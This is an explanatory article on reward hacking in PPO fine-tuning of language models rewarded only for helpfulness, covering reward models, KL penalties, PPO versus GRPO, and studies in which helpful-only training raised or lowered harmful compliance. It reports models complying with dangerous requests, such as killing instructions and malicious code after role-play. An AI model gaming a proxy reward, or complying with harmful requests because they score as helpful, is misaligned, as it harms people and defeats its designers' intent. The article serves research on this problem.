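# Reward hacking in PPO fine-tuning of language models when only helpfulness is rewarded

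## How a language model is fine-tuned against a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a single score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in the early systems, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A well-known weakness of the method is reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse by the standard the designers had in mind. This can happen when a model is trained on a score for helpfulness alone. Such a score has no term for harm, so a model can score higher by complying with a dangerous request than by refusing it.

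### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(*y* | *x*), is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in *y*. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a policy, and the language model being trained is also called the policy.

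Most pipelines follow the order that OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the reference model, which training uses to measure how far the policy has moved.

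Demonstrations are slow and expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or safety rarely have one correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The InstructGPT labellers therefore ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives the reward model 36 pairwise comparisons to learn from.

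The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by an output that produces one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects that number to the annotators' choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs.

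The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predicted choices. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero. A high score means that annotators would probably pick this answer over a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt, not that the answer is good in itself or safe. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time.

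### The objective and the KL penalty

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts drawn from a collection *D*. The second is the KL penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so it grows as the policy gives more answers that are unlikely under the reference model. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model has a penalty of β times 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The smaller β is, the further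 the policy can move from its starting point to increase the reward.

The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. It was trained mostly on comparisons of the supervised model's answers, and its scores are least reliable for text unlike those answers. But the penalty depends only on how far the fine-tuned model moves from the supervised model, so it is the same for a move towards dangerous advice as for an equally large move towards better grammar.

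The objective has an exact solution, but computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, so in practice an algorithm approximates it by sampling. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty token by token. They also mixed next-word training into their main models' fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on public language benchmarks.

### What PPO does

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, before it was used on chatbots. When PPO is applied to a language model, the current policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO makes several passes over the batch to change the policy's probabilities. The process then repeats with a new batch. This training is on-policy, meaning the policy learns only from answers it has just produced.

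Some prompts are easy to score well on, so a raw score is a poor guide to which answers to encourage. PPO therefore trains a value network (or critic), which predicts the reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. The advantage, $\hat A_t$, is roughly the difference between the answer's reward and the value network's prediction at token *t*. If the network predicted 1.0 and the answer scored 1.6, the advantage is +0.6, and the update makes the answer's tokens more likely. A score of 0.4 would make them less likely.

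Implementations usually blend this full difference with shorter-range estimates that rely on the value network's own later predictions. These predictions reduce the noise in the update but also add any errors the network makes.

The policy then changes so as to increase the clipped objective:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

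The token is $a_t$, the text before it is $s_t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With ε = 0.2, making a token with a positive advantage more likely stops increasing the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. For a token with a negative advantage, making it less likely stops helping once its probability has dropped to 0.8 of the old value. The minimum preserves the gradient for tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has become less likely during the update, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and its full gradient pushes the token's probability back up.

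Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mostly because the score collapsed on one task.

The clip and the KL penalty in the RLHF objective are easy to confuse. The clip limits how far the policy moves from its state at the start of the current batch, while the KL penalty discourages a large total change from the frozen reference model. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and when the penalty's coefficient β is small, little in the objective prevents this.

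### PPO beside GRPO in 2026

PPO no longer has the field to itself. Its value network is commonly about as large as the policy, which adds a good deal of memory and computation, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group:

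$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 1, 2 and 4, the mean is 2: the first two get negative advantages, the third gets zero and the last a positive one. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so GRPO cannot credit one passage and blame another.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned value networks after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, though newer results have revived interest in them. Its comparison covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO's method of estimating advantages generally did better when each update used few answers, and GRPO's caught up as the batches grew. On mathematics problems, the best PPO variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage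 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO variant at 1,024 and above. For command-line agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. On these tasks, one PPO setting matched GRPO's result in about a quarter of the computing time.

These rewards came from automatic checks of the outcome, so the figures provide little evidence about training on a learned helpfulness score. The choice of algorithm should matter less for qualities that such a score doesn't measure. Wei and colleagues treat both methods as estimates of the same gradient, the direction of change that raises expected reward fastest. Under either method, an answer that scores well above what the policy usually earns on a prompt gets a positive advantage, regardless of its other qualities.

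### Helpfulness, harmlessness and training on one of them

Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the request. Harmlessness means containing nothing that would injure someone, help a person who means to injure someone, or abuse the reader. Neither term has a precise agreed definition. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let Anthropic's crowdworkers interpret the words, and collected the two kinds of judgement separately. In one task, workers asked for help with ordinary writing, questions and plans, and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer.

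*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. A user asks "How to become a serial killer". Answer A declines and mentions the legal risks, while answer B complies with thorough, well-organised instructions. Annotators who rank only helpfulness should prefer B, and those who rank only harmlessness should prefer A.

The same reversal shows up in trained reward models. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons or mainly on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. On the red-teaming comparisons, the helpfulness score tended to favour the more harmful answer. Red-teaming prompts are designed to create this conflict, though, and a request for a recipe or a cover letter may involve none. Even on demanding tests of helpfulness, the two goals don't always conflict. *Understanding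 Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that harmlessness-trained reward models beat helpfulness-trained ones on tests that penalise answers which look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. Bai and colleagues also showed that reward models trained on both kinds of data can learn to favour help with ordinary requests and refusal of harmful ones.

Single-objective training uses only one of the two, so the reward in the objective above measures only helpfulness, and the formula has no term for harm. Developers sometimes do this on purpose. *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, trained purely helpful models with RLHF as the starting point for a separate round of harmlessness training.

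InstructGPT was a milder case. Its labellers considered toxic or biased content, but during training they prioritized helpfulness when a user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues instead told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

### Reward hacking and its two forms

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the true, or intended, reward is what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward for a given answer. It describes reward hacking as a shift of probability towards answers that do well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward.

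Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward that a policy earns and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a pair π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

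In other words, some change of policy does better on the proxy but worse on the real goal. If π refuses the question about serial killing and π′ answers it but is otherwise identical, a helpfulness-only reward meets the definition for any designer who wanted the refusal.

The condition for hackability is very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards avoid it only when they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Hackability is therefore a weak warning by itself, because it means that some change in policy would raise one reward while lowering the other, but doesn't show whether training will find that change.

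Under a later, stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the second condition as $J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where *r* is the true reward and $\tilde r$ is the proxy.

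Helpfulness training might make a model much more useful on everyday requests and somewhat more dangerous on a few others. Whether the model is then worse overall than before training depends on how heavily its designers weigh harm, so a measured rise in harmful answers is not enough by itself to show that it is worse.

The definitions also cover two failures with different causes. In one, which can be called mis-scoring, the reward model misjudges what it should measure. For example, it may overrate long, confident or elaborately formatted answers that help nobody. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation makes this worse because searching for the highest-scoring answers favours those the reward model overrates, and leads the policy to text that was rare or missing in the comparison data. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore only limited evidence that the reward model will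 score the policy's answers correctly. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. An over-optimised policy has improved on the proxy, even on new prompts, but the problem is what the proxy measures.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of the effect. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against the proxies, either with PPO or by best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the top-scoring one. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.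 Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score available at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

The amount of comparison data also limits how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. The sensible limit on *K* therefore rises only with the logarithm of *M*, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence.

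In both studies the proxy and the gold model were meant to measure the same quality. A reward model can also fail by omission, when it correctly measures a target that leaves out something the designers care about. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner wants three rooms clean and values them equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic. The proxy then ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal can occur. In this example, omission is safe as long as everything left out together matters no more than any single thing the reward includes. A reward for helpfulness alone fails that test whenever the designers would give up a good deal of helpfulness to avoid harm.

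Writers use the term "reward hacking" differently. Liu and colleagues present it as the exploitation of reward-model error, and some writers reserve it for mis-scoring and treat omissions from the reward as a badly specified goal. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers both. Harm under a helpfulness-only reward comes mostly from omission, although a reward model can also wrongly score a harmful answer as helpful. The two problems need different fixes, because more or cleaner helpfulness comparisons reduce mis-scoring but would only increase the reward model's confidence that the full answer about serial killing is more helpful than the refusal.

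## What happens to harmful answers when only helpfulness is rewarded

Rewarding only helpfulness puts no direct penalty on harmful answers, but PPO training with such a reward doesn't always make them more common. In one experiment, the share of harmful answers roughly doubled. In another, it fell by about half, although that model still complied with many unsafe requests.

### A run in which harmful answers doubled

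The clearest increase in harmful answers appears in PPO-H, a baseline in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a way to train for helpfulness and harmlessness together, whereas PPO-H is trained only for helpfulness.

The researchers began with Mistral-7B-SFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned on general chat conversations. The training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 entries, each with one question and two answers. Annotators had separately labelled which answer was more helpful and which was more harmless. The earlier *Safe RLHF* project had trained two scoring networks on these labels. The reward model scores helpfulness, and the cost model gives harmful answers a score above zero. The researchers trained PPO-H against the reward model alone and used the cost model only to score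 its answers afterwards.

| Test prompts and measure | Starting model | PPO-H |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness score | 2.33 | 9.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness score (cost with its sign reversed) | 1.78 | −11.77 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless rate | 69.24% | 38.88% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness score | 5.75 | 9.44 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness score | 5.25 | −5.02 |
| HH-RLHF: harmless rate | 75.17% | 51.25% |

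The share of harmful answers therefore rose from 31% to 61% on about 8,200 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it rose from 25% to 49%. PPO-H was not trained on HH-RLHF, so the increase extended beyond the kind of prompt used in its training.

The gain in helpfulness carried over less well to the unfamiliar prompts in HH-RLHF. PPO-H scored 9.44 for helpfulness there, while models also trained on a safety score reached up to 12.87. This may be because PPO-H learned habits that suit the often harmful requests in PKU-SafeRLHF better than ordinary requests.

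The training settings allowed the policy to move far from the reference model. PPO made two passes over the prompts, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a clip of ε = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of β = 0.05. At this β, one extra point of helpfulness offsets the KL penalty for making an answer about 485 million times as likely as it was under the reference model (1/0.05 = 20, and e²⁰ ≈ 485 million). The average helpfulness gain on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts was 7.2 points.

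One sample prompt asked for a statement that subtly makes fun of someone's appearance. The starting model declined and recommended kindness at length, whereas PPO-H wrote a one-line joke about the person wearing clothes. Few people would call that joke dangerous. A mild insult and instructions for a serious crime count equally in the harmless rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how bad the new answers were. However, the average harmlessness score suggests that many were well past the cost model's threshold.

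### How far to trust the PPO-H figures

Li and colleagues scored every policy with the same reward and cost models used for training. This makes PPO-H's helpfulness score less reliable, more so than its harmlessness score, because PPO had optimised directly against the reward model. Part of the high helpfulness score may come from answers that the reward model overrates. For instance, when a user asked for the area of a 20-sided die, PPO-H used the formula for a flat 20-sided polygon and then got the arithmetic wrong. The starting model had made the same kind of mistake.

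PPO-H was not optimised against the cost model, so over-optimisation of that model can't explain the fall in harmlessness. But the cost model is not independent of the reward model. Both started from LLaMA-7B and were trained on the same dataset, which may contain few answers like those of a heavily optimised Mistral model. The results also have no error bars.

A separate evaluation used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. To assess helpfulness, it compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 129 prompts that were unlikely to draw out harmful content. To assess harmlessness, it did the same on 83 red-team prompts, with instructions that listed 14 kinds of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. GPT-4o rated one of two versions of the researchers' own method clearly higher than the other, although the scoring models had given them similar scores.

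The researchers describe the preferred version as competitive with the two single-objective models, PPO-H and its harmlessness-only counterpart, which fits with GPT-4o also rating PPO-H as helpful. They don't discuss whether GPT-4o confirmed how much PPO-H's harmlessness fell, so the estimate that harmful answers doubled depends on the cost model.

### A run in which unsafe answers became less common

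In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a baseline called Helpful-PPO to compare with models that were also rewarded for following safety rules. Unlike PPO-H's training data, Helpful-PPO's contained no requests for unsafe content, either in the comparisons used to train the reward model or in the prompts used in PPO.

Helpful-PPO often gave unsafe answers to unsafe prompts. The researchers tested their largest version, comparable in size to GPT-4, on 790 such prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled five answers to each prompt and scored them with three automatic graders. Their own classifier flagged 31% of the answers as unsafe, a moderation model flagged 26%, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 14%. For a model also trained on human safety data, the three rates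 were between 0.2% and 1.2%.

The spread between graders shows that harm rates can't be compared reliably across studies, since the rate for the same answers can be twice as high under one definition as under another. The mix of prompts matters just as much. In one test, human evaluators judged only 6.4% of Helpful-PPO's answers unsafe, but 283 of the requests deserved an answer and only 70 called for a refusal.

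Despite these failures, PPO had made the model safer than the supervised model it started from. Mu and colleagues made this comparison with a smaller version, trained with roughly 0.5% of the large one's computing effort. On an internal test that mixed safe and unsafe requests, the share of answers free of disallowed content rose from 71.1% to 84.9%. Unsafe answers therefore fell from 29% to 15%. Wrongful refusals of safe requests remained uncommon, rising from 2.7% to 4.4%. (The paper's appendix prints these two measures under each other's headings, but its discussion and main results make the right order clear.)

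The researchers were surprised by this result. They suggest that the helpfulness data generally encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety, but they did not test this hypothesis. Two sample answers from the large model give it mixed support. Helpful-PPO apologised and refused at length when asked how to make a bomb, but it cheerfully supplied malicious code when asked for some after a long role-play set-up.

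On prompts that called for a firm refusal, the helpful-only reward model gave similar scores to perfect refusals, badly worded refusals and answers with disallowed content. The reward therefore didn't consistently push PPO to replace refusals with compliance, or the reverse. This helps to explain why harm didn't rise, though not why it fell.

One of their additional runs was closer to PPO-H's conditions. The starting model had learned from examples of ideal refusals, and the PPO prompts included unsafe requests, but the reward still came only from the helpful-only reward model. The share of answers without disallowed content fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.2%, while wrongful refusals fell from 10.0% to 4.4%.

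The wording of the refusals, however, did change. Mu and colleagues wanted a brief apology and a plain statement that the model could not help, with no lecture. Among answers to requests that called for a firm refusal, the share that met this standard fell from 56.2% before PPO to zero afterwards, a change that a test counting only unsafe content would have missed.

### A mixed reward and other kinds of harm

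Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, looked beyond compliance with dangerous requests and tracked several specific harms through each stage of training. Their reward came from about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it was not helpfulness-only. The experiment is still relevant here because the reward didn't directly target most of those harms.

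The researchers used four open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and after either PPO or Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Toxicity, meaning offensive or abusive language, hardly changed overall, rising slightly after supervised fine-tuning and falling slightly after PPO or DPO. The researchers attribute this to the data. An automatic classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, so a model trained to imitate them learns some toxic language. But it rated 8.6% of the rejected answers as highly toxic, so the comparisons on the whole favour less toxic text.

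Other measures changed much more. The models' rate of agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements about groups of people rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, an average increase of 150%. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions that test for common falsehoods fell by an average of 25%. However, the models got better at recognising immoral behaviour. They failed to identify 56.8% of the wrong actions described to them before fine-tuning and 38.3% after PPO.

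These headline figures are weak evidence about PPO. The percentages for bias and truthfulness average the results for PPO and DPO, and supervised fine-tuning had already caused most of the change in each. PPO may also have changed the two largest models relatively little, because Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for them, one-fiftieth of the rate used for PPO-H.

Leaks of private information, by contrast, increased by 12%, mostly during the PPO or DPO stage. In the test, a user gave the model details such as a phone number, told it to keep them private, and then asked for them. The researchers suggest that training on comparisons, especially those for helpfulness, made the models more likely to do whatever the user had just asked. If so, the leaks come from the same tendency to comply that leads a helpful model to answer a dangerous request.

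### Evidence from 2022

This concern dates back to the first large RLHF assistants. Bai and colleagues reported that models trained only for helpfulness were "far easier to red-team" than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both kinds started from a 52-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its own behaviour when prompted with helpful, honest and harmless conversations. The KL coefficient was 0.001, which the researchers thought might be too small to matter. But they were comparing two finished models, which doesn't show whether the helpful one became more harmful during PPO. The other model's harmlessness training could explain the whole difference.

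*Constitutional AI* describes a helpful-only model's answers to red-team prompts as typically "quite harmful and toxic". In its example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends a fictitious app. When crowdworkers compared finished models, the purely helpful one fell less far behind on harmlessness than might be expected, because the workers were told to prefer the less evasive answer when two answers were equally harmless, and the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was often evasive.

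Ouyang and colleagues compared the toxicity of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, whose training labels put helpfulness first. They gave both models text openings that often lead to offensive continuations. When told to be safe and respectful, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

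The supervised model that preceded PPO was the least toxic of all, but its continuations also fitted the prompts worst, and the labellers liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken text, so its low toxicity may reflect poor writing rather than safety that PPO later undid.

On ordinary customer prompts, labellers also checked for violent content, harmful advice and similar problems, but these were too rare to show a significant difference between the models. A model can therefore look as safe as another in everyday use and still be more dangerous when a user asks for harmful content.

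### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every part of the set-up, as the table shows.

| Study | Training prompts | What the raters preferred | Starting model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, PPO-H | PKU-SafeRLHF, including harmful requests | The more helpful answer, with harm judged separately | Mistral-7B after general chat fine-tuning | Harmful answers rose from 31% to 61% |
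| Mu and colleagues, Helpful-PPO | No unsafe requests | The more helpful answer, with no unsafe requests among the comparisons | Supervised model trained on helpful conversations | Unsafe answers fell from 29% to 15% |
| Mu and colleagues, additional run | Ordinary and unsafe requests | The same as for Helpful-PPO | Supervised model that had also seen ideal refusals | Unsafe answers stayed near 10%, and refusals in the ideal style disappeared |
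| Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju | Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming conversations | The more helpful or the less harmful answer, depending on the task | Pythia models and Llama-7B after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity hardly changed; bias rose and truthfulness fell, mostly before PPO |
| Bai and colleagues, helpful-only models | Prompts from the comparisons, plus model-written ones | The more helpful and honest answer | 52-billion-parameter model imitating a prompted assistant | Far easier to red-team than models trained for both goals |
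| Ouyang and colleagues | Prompts from customers and labellers | Helpfulness first, with some attention to harm | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | More toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be |

The results for PPO-H and Helpful-PPO disagree most sharply. Both starting models gave harmful answers about 30% of the time on their respective tests, so a difference in initial safety does not obviously explain the disagreement. However, the tests used different prompts and definitions of harm, so the similar rates may be partly a coincidence.

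A more likely explanation is that PPO-H's reward model learned from pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a rater who sets harm aside will often prefer the answer that complies. Helpful-PPO's reward model had no such pairs, and it scored refusals and disallowed answers about equally. The prompts used in PPO may matter too. PPO-H was trained on harmful requests, so any preference for compliance in its reward model could directly raise the probability of harmful answers. Helpful-PPO was trained only on other requests, so its behaviour on harmful ones could change only as a side effect.

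In an additional run, Mu and colleagues included unsafe requests in PPO but kept the neutral reward model, and unsafe answers did not become more common. This suggests that the comparisons, rather than the prompts, make unsafe answers more common. However, that run also began from a model with refusal training, which may have prevented an increase.

Leaving harmful requests out of the comparisons is not a reliable safeguard either, because Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on ordinary requests for help preferred harmful answers. But they tested pairs of answers that a model had produced during red-teaming, while Mu and colleagues compared purpose-written refusals with disallowed answers. A reward model might be neutral between refusing and complying and still prefer the more detailed of two harmful answers.

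None of these studies ran the experiments needed to measure how much of the harm came from harmful requests in the helpfulness comparisons and how much came from harmful requests in the PPO prompts. The first experiment would train two policies from the same starting model, with the same PPO prompts, settings and graders, and vary only whether the helpfulness comparisons included harmful requests. The second would keep the reward model fixed and train one policy with harmful requests in the PPO prompts and one without. Both experiments would measure the policies before and after PPO, on ordinary and red-team requests.

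## How a reward model comes to prefer harmful answers

A reward model can learn to prefer harmful answers even when every annotator follows the instructions and the model predicts their choices well. It can also learn this preference by accident from comparisons that were meant to contain only ordinary requests.

### What the annotators judge

The serial-killer example in Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* shows how correct labels can teach a reward model to prefer harmful answers. The example is an illustration, not a recorded vote, but an annotator would be right to label the full answer, which gives instructions on killing, as more helpful than the refusal. A dataset that keeps only that label records that the instructions were preferred, but not that they are harmful.

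In their experiments, annotators first judged each answer alone against 14 categories of harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, judging separately which was more helpful and which was more harmless.

Annotators were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when the researchers asked for one overall preference. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the drop is larger than it looks. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate ones, but less than 80% of the overall ones. An annotator who has to give one verdict on a thorough but dangerous answer must decide how much the danger matters, and people weigh it differently.

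Dai and colleagues then ran ordinary PPO on the overall preferences, using answers from the first round of their main experiment. In GPT-4's comparisons with the starting model, Alpaca-7B, the PPO model was clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under the researchers' full method. The full method also changed how training used the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the labelling.

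A later project at the same university got better results from a single label. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness together in one label, and also collected separate labels for each. They trained three Alpaca models on each kind of label and compared each one with the same model before this training.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, one label | Helpfulness, two labels | Harmlessness, one label | Harmlessness, two labels |
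|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

*Share of comparisons won against the starting model, as reported by Ji and colleagues.*

Using two labels still worked better, but on Alpaca 1 the difference in harmlessness almost disappeared. A reward model can therefore learn a good deal about safety from overall preferences if annotators take harm into account. How much it learns probably depends on the annotators' instructions, which users who click a thumbs-up button don't get.

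Expert annotators can also prefer unsafe answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between medical answers with clinicians' safety ratings and found that the two could conflict. This can happen even when the user asks for nothing dangerous, since an answer can be attractive overall and still contain unsafe advice.

### How often the more helpful answer is the more harmful one

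PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used in the PPO-H run in which harmful answers doubled, consists largely of deliberately harmful requests. Ji and colleagues wrote safety guidelines for 19 categories of harm, from animal abuse to threats to national security, and had language models write prompts that would violate them at three levels of severity. Models wrote about 78% of the 44,600 prompts. Three small Alpaca models generated the answers, which human annotators labelled with help from AI.

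About half of the dataset's 265,000 question-and-answer pairs are unsafe. Annotators rated 13.5% of the unsafe pairs as minor, meaning slight discomfort or a small, lawful nuisance. They rated 72.5% as moderate, which usually involves breaking the law and requires professional or government intervention, and 14% as severe, with serious effects on whole groups of people.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons. Answer A begins to explain, while answer B declines. B is labeled safer and better overall, but A is labeled more helpful, so a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels learns to prefer A.

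Every pair has both rankings, so anyone with the dataset could count how often the more helpful answer is also the more harmful. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) estimates this for BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the same group. It sampled answers to test prompts from a model not yet optimised for helpfulness or harmlessness, then scored them with a reward model for each. The two reward models ranked only 26.1% of answer pairs in the same order, whereas unrelated scores would agree on half. In the other 74% or so, the answer that scored as more helpful also scored as more harmful. Agreement was nearly the same for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, at 26.0%.

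These figures come from trained models' scores, which may exaggerate the conflict in the human labels. PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts also differ from those of BeaverTails. Still, with a reversal rate near three-quarters, the conflict is probably not confined to a few unusual examples.

Most of these reversals probably don't involve a choice between refusing and complying. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with more than 300,000 comparisons, and only 51,166 of them, at most 17%, paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar share in a set of 43,452 pairs. GPT-4o-mini judged the answer marked as safer to be safe and the other to be unsafe in 16% of them, and judged even the answer marked as safer to be unsafe in 82.2%.

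That last figure is hard to reconcile with the original annotators' finding that about half of all answers were safe. GPT-4o-mini may have been stricter, or the 43,452 pairs may have been an unusually harmful selection. By either count, the annotators were often choosing between two safe answers or two unsafe ones. When both answers are unsafe, a helpfulness label favors the one with clearer steps or fewer gaps. Such pairs teach the reward model to prefer more competent harmful answers, though not to prefer compliance to refusal.

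The remaining sixth is still a lot of data. If the same share holds for the 83,400 entries in the version used for PPO-H, about 13,000 of them pair a safe answer with an unsafe one.

### How the labels become scores

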